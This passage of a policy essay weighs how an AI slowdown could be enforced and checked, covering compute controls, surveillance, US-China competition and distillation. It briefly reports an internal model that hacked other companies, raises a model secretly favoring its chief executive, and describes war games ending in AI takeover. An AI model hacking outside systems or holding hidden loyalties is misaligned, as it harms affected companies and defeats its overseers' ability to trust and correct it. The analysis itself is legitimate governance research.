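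Kokotajlo would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would bring some benefits immediately and make the offer more believable. Friedman would go further and start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and laws that could survive a change of government. That approach looks more durable, but it is slower, and if AI takes over AI research within a year or two, there may be no time to build an agreement step by step.

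The group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. This is weak evidence, because those games started after the hardest political step and the players risked nothing.

The failures are more informative because they show the weak points players found in the plan. In one game, the governments restricted compute without requiring companies to publish their research. Several years passed with little learned about safety, then a new administration lifted the limits and an AI takeover followed. In another game, researchers had made the AI systems safe, but the American president became a dictator and agreed with China's leader to divide the world between them.

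## Who enforces a slowdown, and who can check the enforcer

In that last war game, the two governments that ran the slowdown ended up with the power it was supposed to disperse. An enforcer is whoever can detect and stop AI development that breaks the slowdown's rules. Some people who worry about concentrated power fear the enforcer more than they fear the AI companies.

An expert on AI hardware who advised the US government on chip export controls makes this case under the name thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Advocates of slowing down, the essay complains, write as if a slowdown costs nothing but time. Its argument has four steps:

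1. Slowing AI effectively requires control over the world's compute.
2. Compute is a general-purpose resource, so controlling it means intruding on nearly everyone who uses it.
3. Whoever runs the controls therefore gains great power.
4. That power may become permanent, especially if the controls begin while democracies are already weakening.

thedavidsj thinks the danger from the controls is probably significantly greater than the danger they would prevent, and that a permanent tyranny could be worse than no future at all.

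Critics of a pause raised a similar worry in 2023. They argued that if only some countries paused, research would move to the others or go underground, while the authority enforcing a pause on every country might be strong enough to become a permanent tyranny. They also argued that because governments don't pause most new technologies, the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to pause this one.

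### Whether slowing AI requires control of compute

A deep slowdown needs much more enforcement than a mild one. Limiting the gap between a company's internal and public models requires auditors at only a handful of companies. But an eightfold slowdown might require cutting research compute by 95 percent, which can't work if developers can get chips that nobody knows about.

How much an enforcer has to see also depends on what the rule distinguishes:

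| Rule | What the enforcer has to know | Whom it watches |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on new AI chips | How many chips the factories make, and who buys them | Chipmakers and large buyers |
| Cap on training runs | Whether a large data center is training a model, and for how long | Owners of large data centers |
| Required split between customers and research | What each group of chips is doing | Developers and possibly their customers |
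| Ban on some kinds of research | What researchers are working on | Individual researchers |

A rule based only on the number of chips is the crudest option. It requires the least surveillance, because officials don't need to know how the chips are used, but it also does the most damage to harmless uses.

Light controls may become more intrusive, because better algorithms force inspectors to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If the limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues had to fall threefold a year to keep up, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor consumer computers, so they would restrict research on algorithms instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would check on these people through interviews,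 whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, putting them under heavy surveillance even if everyone else hardly noticed.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that ordinary devices are nowhere near needing controls. The largest training run spread across scattered computers has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model. According to AI 2040, training one leading model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers. But after four years of threefold annual improvements, the same model would take roughly one device in a thousand, which is still far too many for a criminal gang but perhaps not for a large state.

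### Uranium, Xanax and AI chips

Defenders of chip controls often note that governments have tracked uranium for decades without becoming tyrannies. In response, thedavidsj argues that uranium can be tracked without broad surveillance because, in large quantities, it has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Inspectors can watch the fuel and the reactors without monitoring the homes and factories that use the electricity. AI chips, however, are used directly in a huge range of legitimate work. thedavidsj spent months looking for a technical way to catch only the excessively risky uses while leaving nearly everyone else's privacy intact, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

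The comparison still works for supply, because a few companies make the chips, as a few make enriched uranium, and inspectors can follow both from the factory. It doesn't work for rules that depend on what people do with the chips. Inspectors may be able to tell training from ordinary use without reading anyone's conversations, but they can't tell a chemistry student from a bomb-maker that way. So the uranium precedent supports the first two rules in the table much better than the last two. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and some rules that make sellers check who their customers are.

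Alexander prefers a comparison with Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug that the US government treats as a controlled substance. Factories that make it have to register and accept inspections. Pharmacies have to register, prove that they are secure, and enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients put up with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and few people would call the result a police state. AI 2040 would treat chip factories, their customers and data centers in much the same way. Alexander guesses that chipmaking, now about as annoyingly regulated as the average American industry, would become more annoyingly regulated than 95 percent of American industries.

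This is a good answer to people who think that registering a factory leads to dictatorship, but a weaker answer to the third step of the objection, because the harm a corrupt inspector can do depends on what the inspector controls. An official who cut off the supply of Xanax could make many patients miserable, but couldn't decide which company dominates the economy or whether the opposition can use the same AI as the government. AI 2040 would also let the United States or China halt the chips remotely, a power no foreign government has over pharmacies.

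Alexander himself brings up cocaine, where enforcement led to no-knock raids and drug cartels. Cocaine smugglers can make fortunes, while demand for Xanax is mostly legal. An H100 costs about $40,000, and people already smuggle chips. A strict slowdown would make a hidden chip worth much more, so enforcement might end up looking more like hunting for cocaine than inspecting pharmacies.

### Chip rules that already exist

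Alexander also argues that the United States has already adopted much of what critics call dystopian. He lists five controls, including requirements that chipmakers vet their customers, ensure those customers vet their own, and have an outside laboratory test the chips. Alexander writes that the Trump administration enacted all five in January 2026 and that hardly anyone complained.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China and Macau. Officials used to presume they would refuse these exports, but now they decide case by case. An exporter has to show, for example, that the buyer screens remote users and that total shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of the product's American sales. These requirements don't apply to a company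 selling chips to a data center in Texas. The rule suggests that chipmakers can handle the paperwork, but Americans have not yet accepted inspections of that kind at home.

It also gives some idea of how an enforcer might work. The rule took effect the day it was published, without a public comment period, because export control law exempts it from the usual procedure. The same law prevents companies from using the ordinary process for challenging an agency's decisions in court, although they can still bring constitutional claims. Congress wrote these exemptions to deal with foreign threats. If an administration used the same powers to slow American developers, it could choose which of them got chips, and the choice would be hard to challenge.

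### Whether the power would last

Scher and colleagues think a government could abuse parts of their agreement, including the centralized data centers and the tracking of researchers. They still consider the present course more dangerous, because they expect that between one and ten people would control a superintelligence built by a private company with little public oversight.

An agency that can stop others from building superintelligence is dangerous, but much less dangerous than one that has a superintelligence of its own. That difference disappears if the agency or the army may do the research that the agency forbids to everyone else.

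The point about weakening democracies is harder to answer. Advocates usually imagine an agency run by people like themselves, but a later president will appoint its head. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the agency's authority narrow, sharing control among several countries and making its work transparent. All three would help, though a president with a loyal legislature could expand the agency's authority and end its transparency.

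The agency's staff are another safeguard, at least at first. Inspectors who are ordered to shut down an opposition newspaper's computers can refuse or tell a reporter. If AI systems take over the inspections, there will be no inspectors to do either. A law could require a named human official to approve every shutdown, which would slow shutdowns somewhat but preserve one of the fast checks.

For someone mainly concerned about concentrated power, a slowdown is worth having only if it reduces that danger more than its enforcement increases it. Nobody has measured the two effects against each other, and the answer probably differs between a cap on chip production and a worldwide system that monitors what everyone does with AI.

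### How much a government could read

AI 2040 promises privacy to people who use AI, but inspectors also have to make sure that a data center serving customers isn't secretly training a model. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would let governments tap the optical cables inside data centers and read the traffic as plain text. AI 2040 expects the whole economy to run on AI by then, so that traffic would include business plans, engineering designs and election strategies.

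The plan's main protection is "zero data retention", meaning that a company doesn't store what customers ask or what the AI answers. The critic points out that little of the world's AI would have it. The plan caps fully private use at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, about a seventeenth of what OpenAI has now. Another 100 million could have a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion could have none. If every category reached its cap, one chip in a million would be fully private and about one in a thousand would have the weaker guarantee.

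AI 2040 also bans the training of new open-weight models, so people could not escape by running an up-to-date model on their own machines. Alexander acknowledges that this reduces freedom, but argues that companies might stop giving away such expensive models by 2030 anyway.

In a reply to the critique, Kokotajlo concedes that the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with a much larger share of private use, which suggests that the strictest limits are not essential. He also argues that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about how it works.

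Another commenter asks whether the plan would change much, since the US government can in theory already access conversations with commercial models. Companies can already read them. Alexander recounts that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user's violent messages. The company's leaders decided against it, and months after the debate the user killed eight people in Canada. The reply is that the government now has to ask a company for records and give a reason, true or false, but wouldn't have to ask if it had its own tap.

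That difference matters for checking the enforcer, because a company that receives a demand can refuse it, fight it in court or at least know it happened. If governments need taps to verify a slowdown, a safer arrangement would give them only the information the rule requires, such as whether the chips are training a model, and would put the equipment under the joint control of parties that distrust each other.

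### What happens when the enforcers disagree

The critic's first complaint is that AI 2040 describes in detail how the United States and China could destroy each other's data centers but gives no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the story, Chinese regulators want to allow a new training method and American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries in the story ban what most of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

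Agreements normally exist to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable. The critic cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different outcomes than a test of strength would. The critic asks whether the plan, without such a procedure, amounts to a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

The omission may be hard to repair because the United States and China can deadlock if they have one vote each, and neither wants to give other countries the deciding vote. The trade example also has a weakness, because a procedure can't bind a great power that no longer wants it. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

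Kokotajlo answers that the group debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design, and that even an unstructured deal with published research is better than no deal. The last point is reasonable on safety grounds. But the critic adds that leaders in Washington and Beijing would be accepting a definite danger in place of a vague one from AI, since a rival could cripple their economy. China might even start the mutual destruction on purpose if its economy depended less on AI chips.

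When two countries have an equal say in which methods to ban, the effect of the procedure depends mostly on what happens when they disagree. If a disputed method stays banned until both agree to allow it, either country can hold back the other, but if it stays legal until both object, neither can stop it alone. One compromise would be to ban the method for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while scientists from several countries study it. Each government would then have to defend its position in public.

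The two governments could also make the threat less extreme. If chips needed codes from the other country to keep running, a country with a complaint could withhold the codes for 1 percent of its rival's chips and expect to lose 1 percent of its own. It would then have a way to show that it was serious without wrecking both economies. (This is an original suggestion, and the countries would still have to agree on what counts as a fair response.)

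### Whether the enforcers would keep the power for themselves

Another commenter on the critique argues more generally that any plan to slow AI and spread power has a variant that slows AI in the same way but leaves power with the people carrying out the plan. The governments and companies involved, the commenter says, will always prefer that variant. The commenter quotes AI 2040's claim that its deal benefits everyone worried about concentrated power except those who would otherwise hold it, and asks why China wouldn't then demand the same deal without the privacy rules.

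The argument can't hold for every agreement. Rulers have sometimes accepted constitutions and courts that limited them, often because they weren't sure of staying in power and wanted protection from the next ruler. Governments also disagree with each other, so they can't always settle on a version that suits them all. Kokotajlo replies that power can be more or less concentrated, and that control by several governments, some of them real democracies, is much better than one global dictator. The critic doubts that democracies other than the United States would get much influence, because China wouldn't accept being outvoted.

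Still, the argument is right that mutual inspection leaves a gap, because it protects only the promises governments make to each other. If China trains a forbidden model, the United States is worse off and has a reason to object. But if both governments start reading their own citizens' conversations, neither has harmed the other, so neither has a reason to enforce the privacy rules.

Somebody else has to want those rules enforced. One commenter suggests that companies with equally good models would compete on privacy, and that European governments would want AI they could trust with state secrets. The critic doubts that Europe would extend this protection to foreigners, and would rather keep open-weight models as an escape route. Open-weight models, like strong encryption, can protect even people who don't use them, because if enough ordinary people use them, users don't stand out as suspects.

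Alexander also fears that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban on open-weight models but skip the duty to publish research. A legislature could reduce this risk by adopting the publication rule first, or by writing the open-weight ban so that it lapses if an independent auditor reports that companies have stopped publishing. A government could still repeal that clause, but it would have to do so openly.

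### Five ways to divide the enforcer's power

An enforcer is easier to check if different people can start a halt, end it and grant exceptions. The main designs divide these powers in very different ways:

| Design | Who can start a halt | Who can end it | Likeliest abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world body | Its council | Its council | Exemptions for its strongest members |
| National regulators with mutual inspection | Each government at home, and abroad by threat | Each government, if the others tolerate it | Governments agree to ignore their citizens' rights |
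| Approval keys split among three bodies | Any one body, by not signing | All three together | One body withholds its signature to extract favors |
| Legislature and courts, with a sunset clause | A majority of the legislature | A court, or anyone able to block renewal | The executive stretches its emergency powers |
| Local vetoes | Voters in each town | The same voters | Towns block useful projects, and companies that have already built gain |

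A world body can apply one rule everywhere, so companies can't escape it by moving. But nobody outside the body is strong enough to overrule it. Existing international bodies avoid this danger because they have little power to enforce their rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect reactors and report violations, but punishment is up to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia used its veto to protect Syria after Syria broke its promise to give up chemical weapons. A global AI agency with the same limits probably wouldn't become a tyrant, but it probably couldn't stop a great power either.

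National regulators who inspect each other fall in between. No single government can stop everyone, and a company treated unfairly in one country may be able to move to another. According to Alexander, AI 2040 predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. These companies would give one another some protection. The design's weakness, as just described, is that the governments have little reason to protect anyone but themselves.

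Buterin would instead build the check into the hardware. Each industrial AI chip would contain a trusted module that lets the chip run only if it receives signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The scheme is "all-or-nothing", in the wording Windows Central quotes. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

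This makes selective enforcement, the most worrying abuse, very difficult. It also makes military exemptions harder to grant than under an ordinary law, where an official can add one. But it works only on chips that contain the module, so a state with older chips or its own factory could avoid it. And because a halt affects hospitals and weapons laboratories alike, the signers might be reluctant to use it until very late.

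Requiring all three signatures also makes it much easier to stop AI than to keep it running. Suppose each body has a 1 percent chance in any week of failing to sign, because of a strike, a cyberattack or a quarrel. The chance of at least one unplanned halt in a year is then 1 − 0.99^156, or about 79 percent. If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance would fall to about 1.5 percent, but two bodies could then keep AI running over the third one's objection. The bodies could reduce accidents by issuing signatures several weeks ahead, at the cost of a slower halt. (The failure rate is invented.)

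One advantage of legislatures and courts is that they already exist and people know how to challenge them. A sunset clause does little, however, if the official who holds the power can extend it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American state of emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 46 years later. Renewal by a vote of the whole legislature is better, and a requirement for some opposition votes would be better still.

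Courts are too slow to review every decision about chips, but they can review a pattern of decisions. To do so, they need written orders with reasons, which the government did not supply in full when it blocked Claude Fable. A law could make any shutdown order expire after 30 days unless a judge confirms it, so that court delays would not keep the order in force.

The designs can also work together. An international agency could inspect and publish its findings but have no power to switch anything off, while national legislatures authorize a halt and courts hear complaints. An official who wanted to abuse such a system would need help from several of these institutions. The same requirement would delay an official with good reason to act fast, so legislatures should authorize emergency measures in advance.

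### What local votes on data centers can slow

American voters used the most dispersed kind of check on power when they voted on data centers on November 3, 2026. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters chose the more restrictive side every time except in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Four Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and others, including Granville and Urbana, banned all data centers. Some votes, in Illinois for example, were only advisory.

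Most of these voters were not trying to restrain AI companies' power. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger about utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. A company that built its own clean power station and paid generous local taxes might win over many of these voters without becoming any more accountable for its AI.

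A town's veto also applies only within the town. In April, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved limits on future data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). The city already had a $15 billion project for OpenAI and Oracle that would need an estimated 3.5 gigawatts (Ballotpedia, 2026), and the vote restricted later projects.

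Developers can also go elsewhere. Even if every town in the country were as hostile as the places that voted in November, each with a 40 in 41 chance of refusing, a company that tried 100 towns would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that accepted. Its actual chances are better, because opponents organize votes where opposition is strong.

The 25-megawatt limits are also loose as a way to slow AI. A town with such a limit would keep out the largest campuses but still allow a data center that could train a model the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 of them. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold, in about 13 days.

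Local bans may also favor companies that have already built their data centers, although nobody designed them to. These companies keep their existing sites, while newcomers have to find sites under tighter rules.

These votes would matter more if states followed, because city rules carry much less weight than a statewide ban would, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium that would have ended in November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, which follows state legislation. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause. Georgia voters also gave Democrats control of the commission that regulates the state's utilities,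 so opponents of data centers may find allies there.

State moratoriums can have expiry dates, as Maine's did. A moratorium proposed in a Georgia bill would last until December 2028, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a citywide data center ban that has no expiry date and that only another vote can lift, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. The city council can't lift the ban in a private deal, but voters may find it hard to correct a mistake quickly.

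Local vetoes are an excellent protection against tyranny. No town can halt anyone else's AI, and a company or president who wants to capture the system has to win over dozens of electorates. Ruddock reports that a network linked to a political group funded by AI investors spent millions on this year's races and achieved little. But voters in Ohio can't inspect a model, tell whether it is being used for research or customer service, or coordinate a restart. They can make computing power scarcer and more expensive and slow the industry's growth, but nobody controls by how much.

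### Keeping power balanced without a slowdown

Someone who distrusts every enforcer might prefer to let AI advance and make sure that many people have it. Developers could give everyone an AI assistant, improve it slightly, give everyone the improved version, and repeat. If each improvement is small enough, a developer that keeps the new version to itself still can't overpower everyone who has the old one.

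This also needs an enforcer to stop developers from skipping a step or secretly using their AI to build the next five versions. Enforcement requires inspections of the largest data centers, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to shut down a developer that breaks the rules. It therefore needs many of the same measures as a slowdown.

The reply is largely right, but the two approaches are still not equally dangerous. If progress is gradual and the leading companies are close to one another, a government can do a lot by making them release models promptly and by watching a few firms, without keeping a list of everyone who owns chips. This light supervision is not enough if AI starts to improve itself within weeks or if secret projects become possible.

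To estimate roughly how small the steps in capability would have to be, suppose power is an AI system's capability multiplied by the compute available to run it. If a leader has a share s of the world's compute and a new model g times as capable as everyone else's, the leader has power gs and the others together have 1 − s. The others can hold the leader back only if g is less than (1 − s)/s.

| Leader's share of compute | Largest safe step | Time to take it at today's pace |
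|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4-fold | 7.2 months |
| 40% | 1.5-fold | 2.1 months |
| 50% or more | None | None |

The calculation assumes everyone else would act together, which they rarely do, so the safe steps are probably smaller. It also leaves out any advantage attackers have over defenders. A leader with 40 percent of the world's compute would have to share each new model within about two months, and one with more than half would be too strong even if everyone had the same model. Someone would then have to take compute from the leader or build much more for everyone else.

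## Whether slowing down gives the lead to less accountable actors

Any rule that holds back the strongest developer helps whoever is second. Opponents of slowing AI in the United States often say that China is second, and that its government answers to fewer people than an American company or president does. They usually take the claim about accountability for granted, though it depends on which actors one compares.

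### Four tests of accountability

The claim is easier to check if we define an actor's accountability by whether people can vote it out, sue it, audit it, or quit working for it and say why.

| Actor | Voted out | Sued | Audited | Abandoned by its staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | No, though a board can sometimes replace the chief executive | Yes, slowly | Partly | Yes |
| US executive | Yes, every four years | Yes, with large exceptions | Yes, except for much secret work | Civilians can resign, but soldiers mostly can't |
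| Chinese state | No | Local agencies sometimes, top leaders no | Only by bodies that answer to the Communist Party | People can resign, but public criticism is dangerous |
| Covert project | No | Only after somebody exposes it | No | People may be able to leave, but risk prison if they talk |

Audits of American companies are weak. According to IFP, no law requires companies to disclose most of the information that would show how far they have automated their research. California and New York make them publish safety frameworks that cover internal models, but neither state's law would have required OpenAI to reveal that an internal model had hacked other companies. California protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that their employer is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. It is less clear that this protection would cover someone who reported that a model secretly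 favored the chief executive.

American companies do better on the last test. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, key staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his warning (*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan, 2026). Another safety researcher, who had left two weeks earlier to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. It is hard to imagine employees of a Chinese state laboratory criticizing it this publicly.

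The US president is the only actor in the table whom ordinary voters can remove. China abolished the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. But only about 4 percent of the world's people live in the United States. A Brazilian can't vote in either country, though she may still prefer a government that its citizens can vote out.

The Chinese state is less accountable than the US executive, and a covert project run by any country is less accountable than either. A secret American military project would be less accountable in some ways than a Chinese company that published its models, because outsiders could examine those models.

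### When one company slows

A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by at most its own lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and cuts its pace in half. The next company catches up after six months and leads from then on. The frontier is then three months behind where it would have been, and the delay stops growing.

If the next company is also American, the four tests have similar results for both companies, so the public loses little accountability. Meta is one exception, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and the other shareholders can't remove him.

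Staff can also slow a company by leaving. In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, asked safety-minded employees to leave all the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio, 2026). He rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build AI safely. He offers his nonprofit, LawZero, as an alternative employer. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

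Bengio addressed his call to every company, but employees decide individually whether to resign, and the company with the most safety-minded staff would probably lose the most people. The call could therefore mainly slow the most cautious company, and might not slow even that one much, since the people who make models more capable could stay.

Resignations tell the public something, as Coxon's did. But the first few are the most informative, and each one removes somebody who could have refused an order or noticed a hidden loyalty in a model. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Staff at several companies might achieve more by agreeing to leave together if any of their employers crossed a stated line. This would only work while the companies still needed them.

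### How far China is behind

The consequences are larger if the next developer is in another country. IFP puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven. A Mozilla report puts the best Chinese open-weight models only four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Other estimates measure the gap in performance instead of time. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. The Chinese government owns China Daily, but its figure fits the same trend.

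A small percentage gap in test scores can be a meaningful difference. If one model scores 95 out of 100 and another scores 92, the gap is about 3 percent, but the weaker model fails 60 percent more often. The percentages also don't show how long the weaker model's developer would need to catch up.

The gap in compute is much wider. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that it and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much. China makes up part of the difference by buying American chips legally, smuggling others, ordering chips through companies in third countries, and renting compute abroad. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

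### When one country slows

If the United States slowed alone and Chinese developers kept their present pace, the slowdown would delay the frontier by at most about eight months. American courts, legislatures and voters would then have little power over the leading developers.

Kokotajlo argues that this is too pessimistic, because much Chinese progress is "parasitic" on American progress. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese developers learn from what American companies do in public, such as Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents. They also benefit from leaks, from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and probably from spying. He concludes that slowing American AI may be the most effective way to slow Chinese AI. He guesses that requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers would slow American progress by 25 to 50 percent and let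 China catch up only a little, though he says he hasn't worked this out in detail.

How long the American lead would last depends on how much of China's progress relies on American work. Suppose the United States leads by L months and slows its progress by a fraction f. If a share d of Chinese progress slows by the same fraction and the rest continues as before, China catches up after L/((1 − d)f) months. The table uses IFP's figure of eight months for L.

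| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American work | US slows by a quarter | US slows by half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 months | 16 months |
| Half | 64 months | 32 months |
| Three-quarters | 128 months | 64 months |
| All | Never | Never |

In the earlier examples, a legislature needed 18 months to apply and enforce a law it had already passed. All but one of these entries leave that much time. But the larger figures are probably too optimistic, because Chinese developers would have less to copy as they got closer.

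Nobody knows how much of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI is due to distillation. In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

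Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show how the method works. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. A Chinese team can reuse an expensive answer many times after paying for it once.

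But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and the student model still needs a lot of compute. IFP notes that the smaller the student is relative to its teacher, the less it can learn. Copying alone doesn't easily explain how Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so some of the learning also flows from China to the US.

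IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months to the US lead. If that is right, distillation cuts China's lag nearly in half. Chinese progress might still continue if American progress stopped, because a steady lag of seven or eight months is consistent both with China copying everything and with China advancing independently at the same speed. An American slowdown would provide the best evidence of which is happening, but it would be a risky test.

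The evidence suggests that slowing the United States would also slow China, but by less, so the American lead would shrink. A mild slowdown of a year or two therefore looks much safer than a long unilateral pause. American companies could reduce copying of their models by keeping the best ones to themselves, but that would widen the gap between the AI available to their own staff and the AI available to the American public.

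### When rivals slow together

A joint slowdown avoids this problem as long as both countries keep to it. Davidson's second big worry about AI 2040, after the speed of a possible collapse, is that if the deal failed, China would be much better placed to win a race than it is today. He points out in his essay for Forethought that the plan would bring China close to the United States in both compute and algorithms.

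Under the ten-to-five rule, an American intelligence explosion would go from being five times as fast as China's to about 1.5 times as fast. If the two countries destroyed each other's new data centers, America would again have 10 times as much compute as China, as it does today, but China would keep the published algorithms and probably the latest chip technology.

China's industry could help it rebuild faster. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists areas where China already leads, including batteries, drones, power plants and industrial robots. IFP adds that China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year.

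Davidson thinks a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator, the worst outcome for anyone worried about concentrated power. But he calls the objection "far from decisive", because he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the chance of Chinese dominance. He would like a version that preserves more of the current balance of power.

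His comparison gives little weight to other countries. By the calculation at the end of the previous section, China, with a fifth of the world's compute in 2040, would need a model more than four times as capable as everyone else's to overpower the rest of the world combined. But that assumes the rest of the world cooperates, and an intelligence explosion could produce a fourfold advantage very quickly.

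Keeping the American lead is also dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a superintelligence able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Those people could be the heads of one company, the leader of a government project or part of the security services. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and liberal democracy would depend on their goodwill. A race increases the danger because it favors quick, secret development with no public input.

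The tests of accountability assess actors as they are now, when a president still needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A president who no longer needed them could ignore a lost election or a court order. Americans would then have roughly as little power to hold the president accountable as foreigners already have.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on trust in the American winner. Suppose that without a deal the United States has a 90 percent chance of winning a race, and China 10 percent. If a deal fails, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. A Chinese victory leads to permanent, unaccountable rule 90 percent of the time, and a deal that holds does so 5 percent of the time. (All these numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk of losing control of AI.)

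| Chance that an American victory leads to permanent, unaccountable rule | How likely the deal must be to hold to be worth making |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 49% |
| 40% | 27% |

People who trust American institutions to survive superintelligence should want a very reliable deal before giving up the lead, but those who don't should accept a shaky one. Better domestic checks would make an American lead less dangerous. Kokotajlo suggests a law that lets the government regulate AI but has the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions. Such a law would be useful however much one trusts American institutions.

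### Whether self-interest could sustain a joint pause

People who expect any deal to fail often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if they had held back. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma instead. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.)

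With these payoffs, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, and to race if its rival races. It is stable for both to hold back or for both to race, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too.

The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. Advocates of racing usually assume the same. But if these assumptions are true, the side that is behind has a reason to attack before the leader finishes, and an uncontrolled system would be strong enough to destroy the country that built it. Otherwise the danger is smaller, but so is the reason to race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, takes the second view and argues that neither country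 can achieve true technological dominance.

Katzke and Futerman also show how the cooperation could fail. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. If inspections lowered its estimate of the chance that China will build to below 10 percent, it would decide not to.

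*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when a pause is in each country's interest. In its model, two countries each choose to pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe means a loss of C for each country. If a country that raced wins, it causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers.

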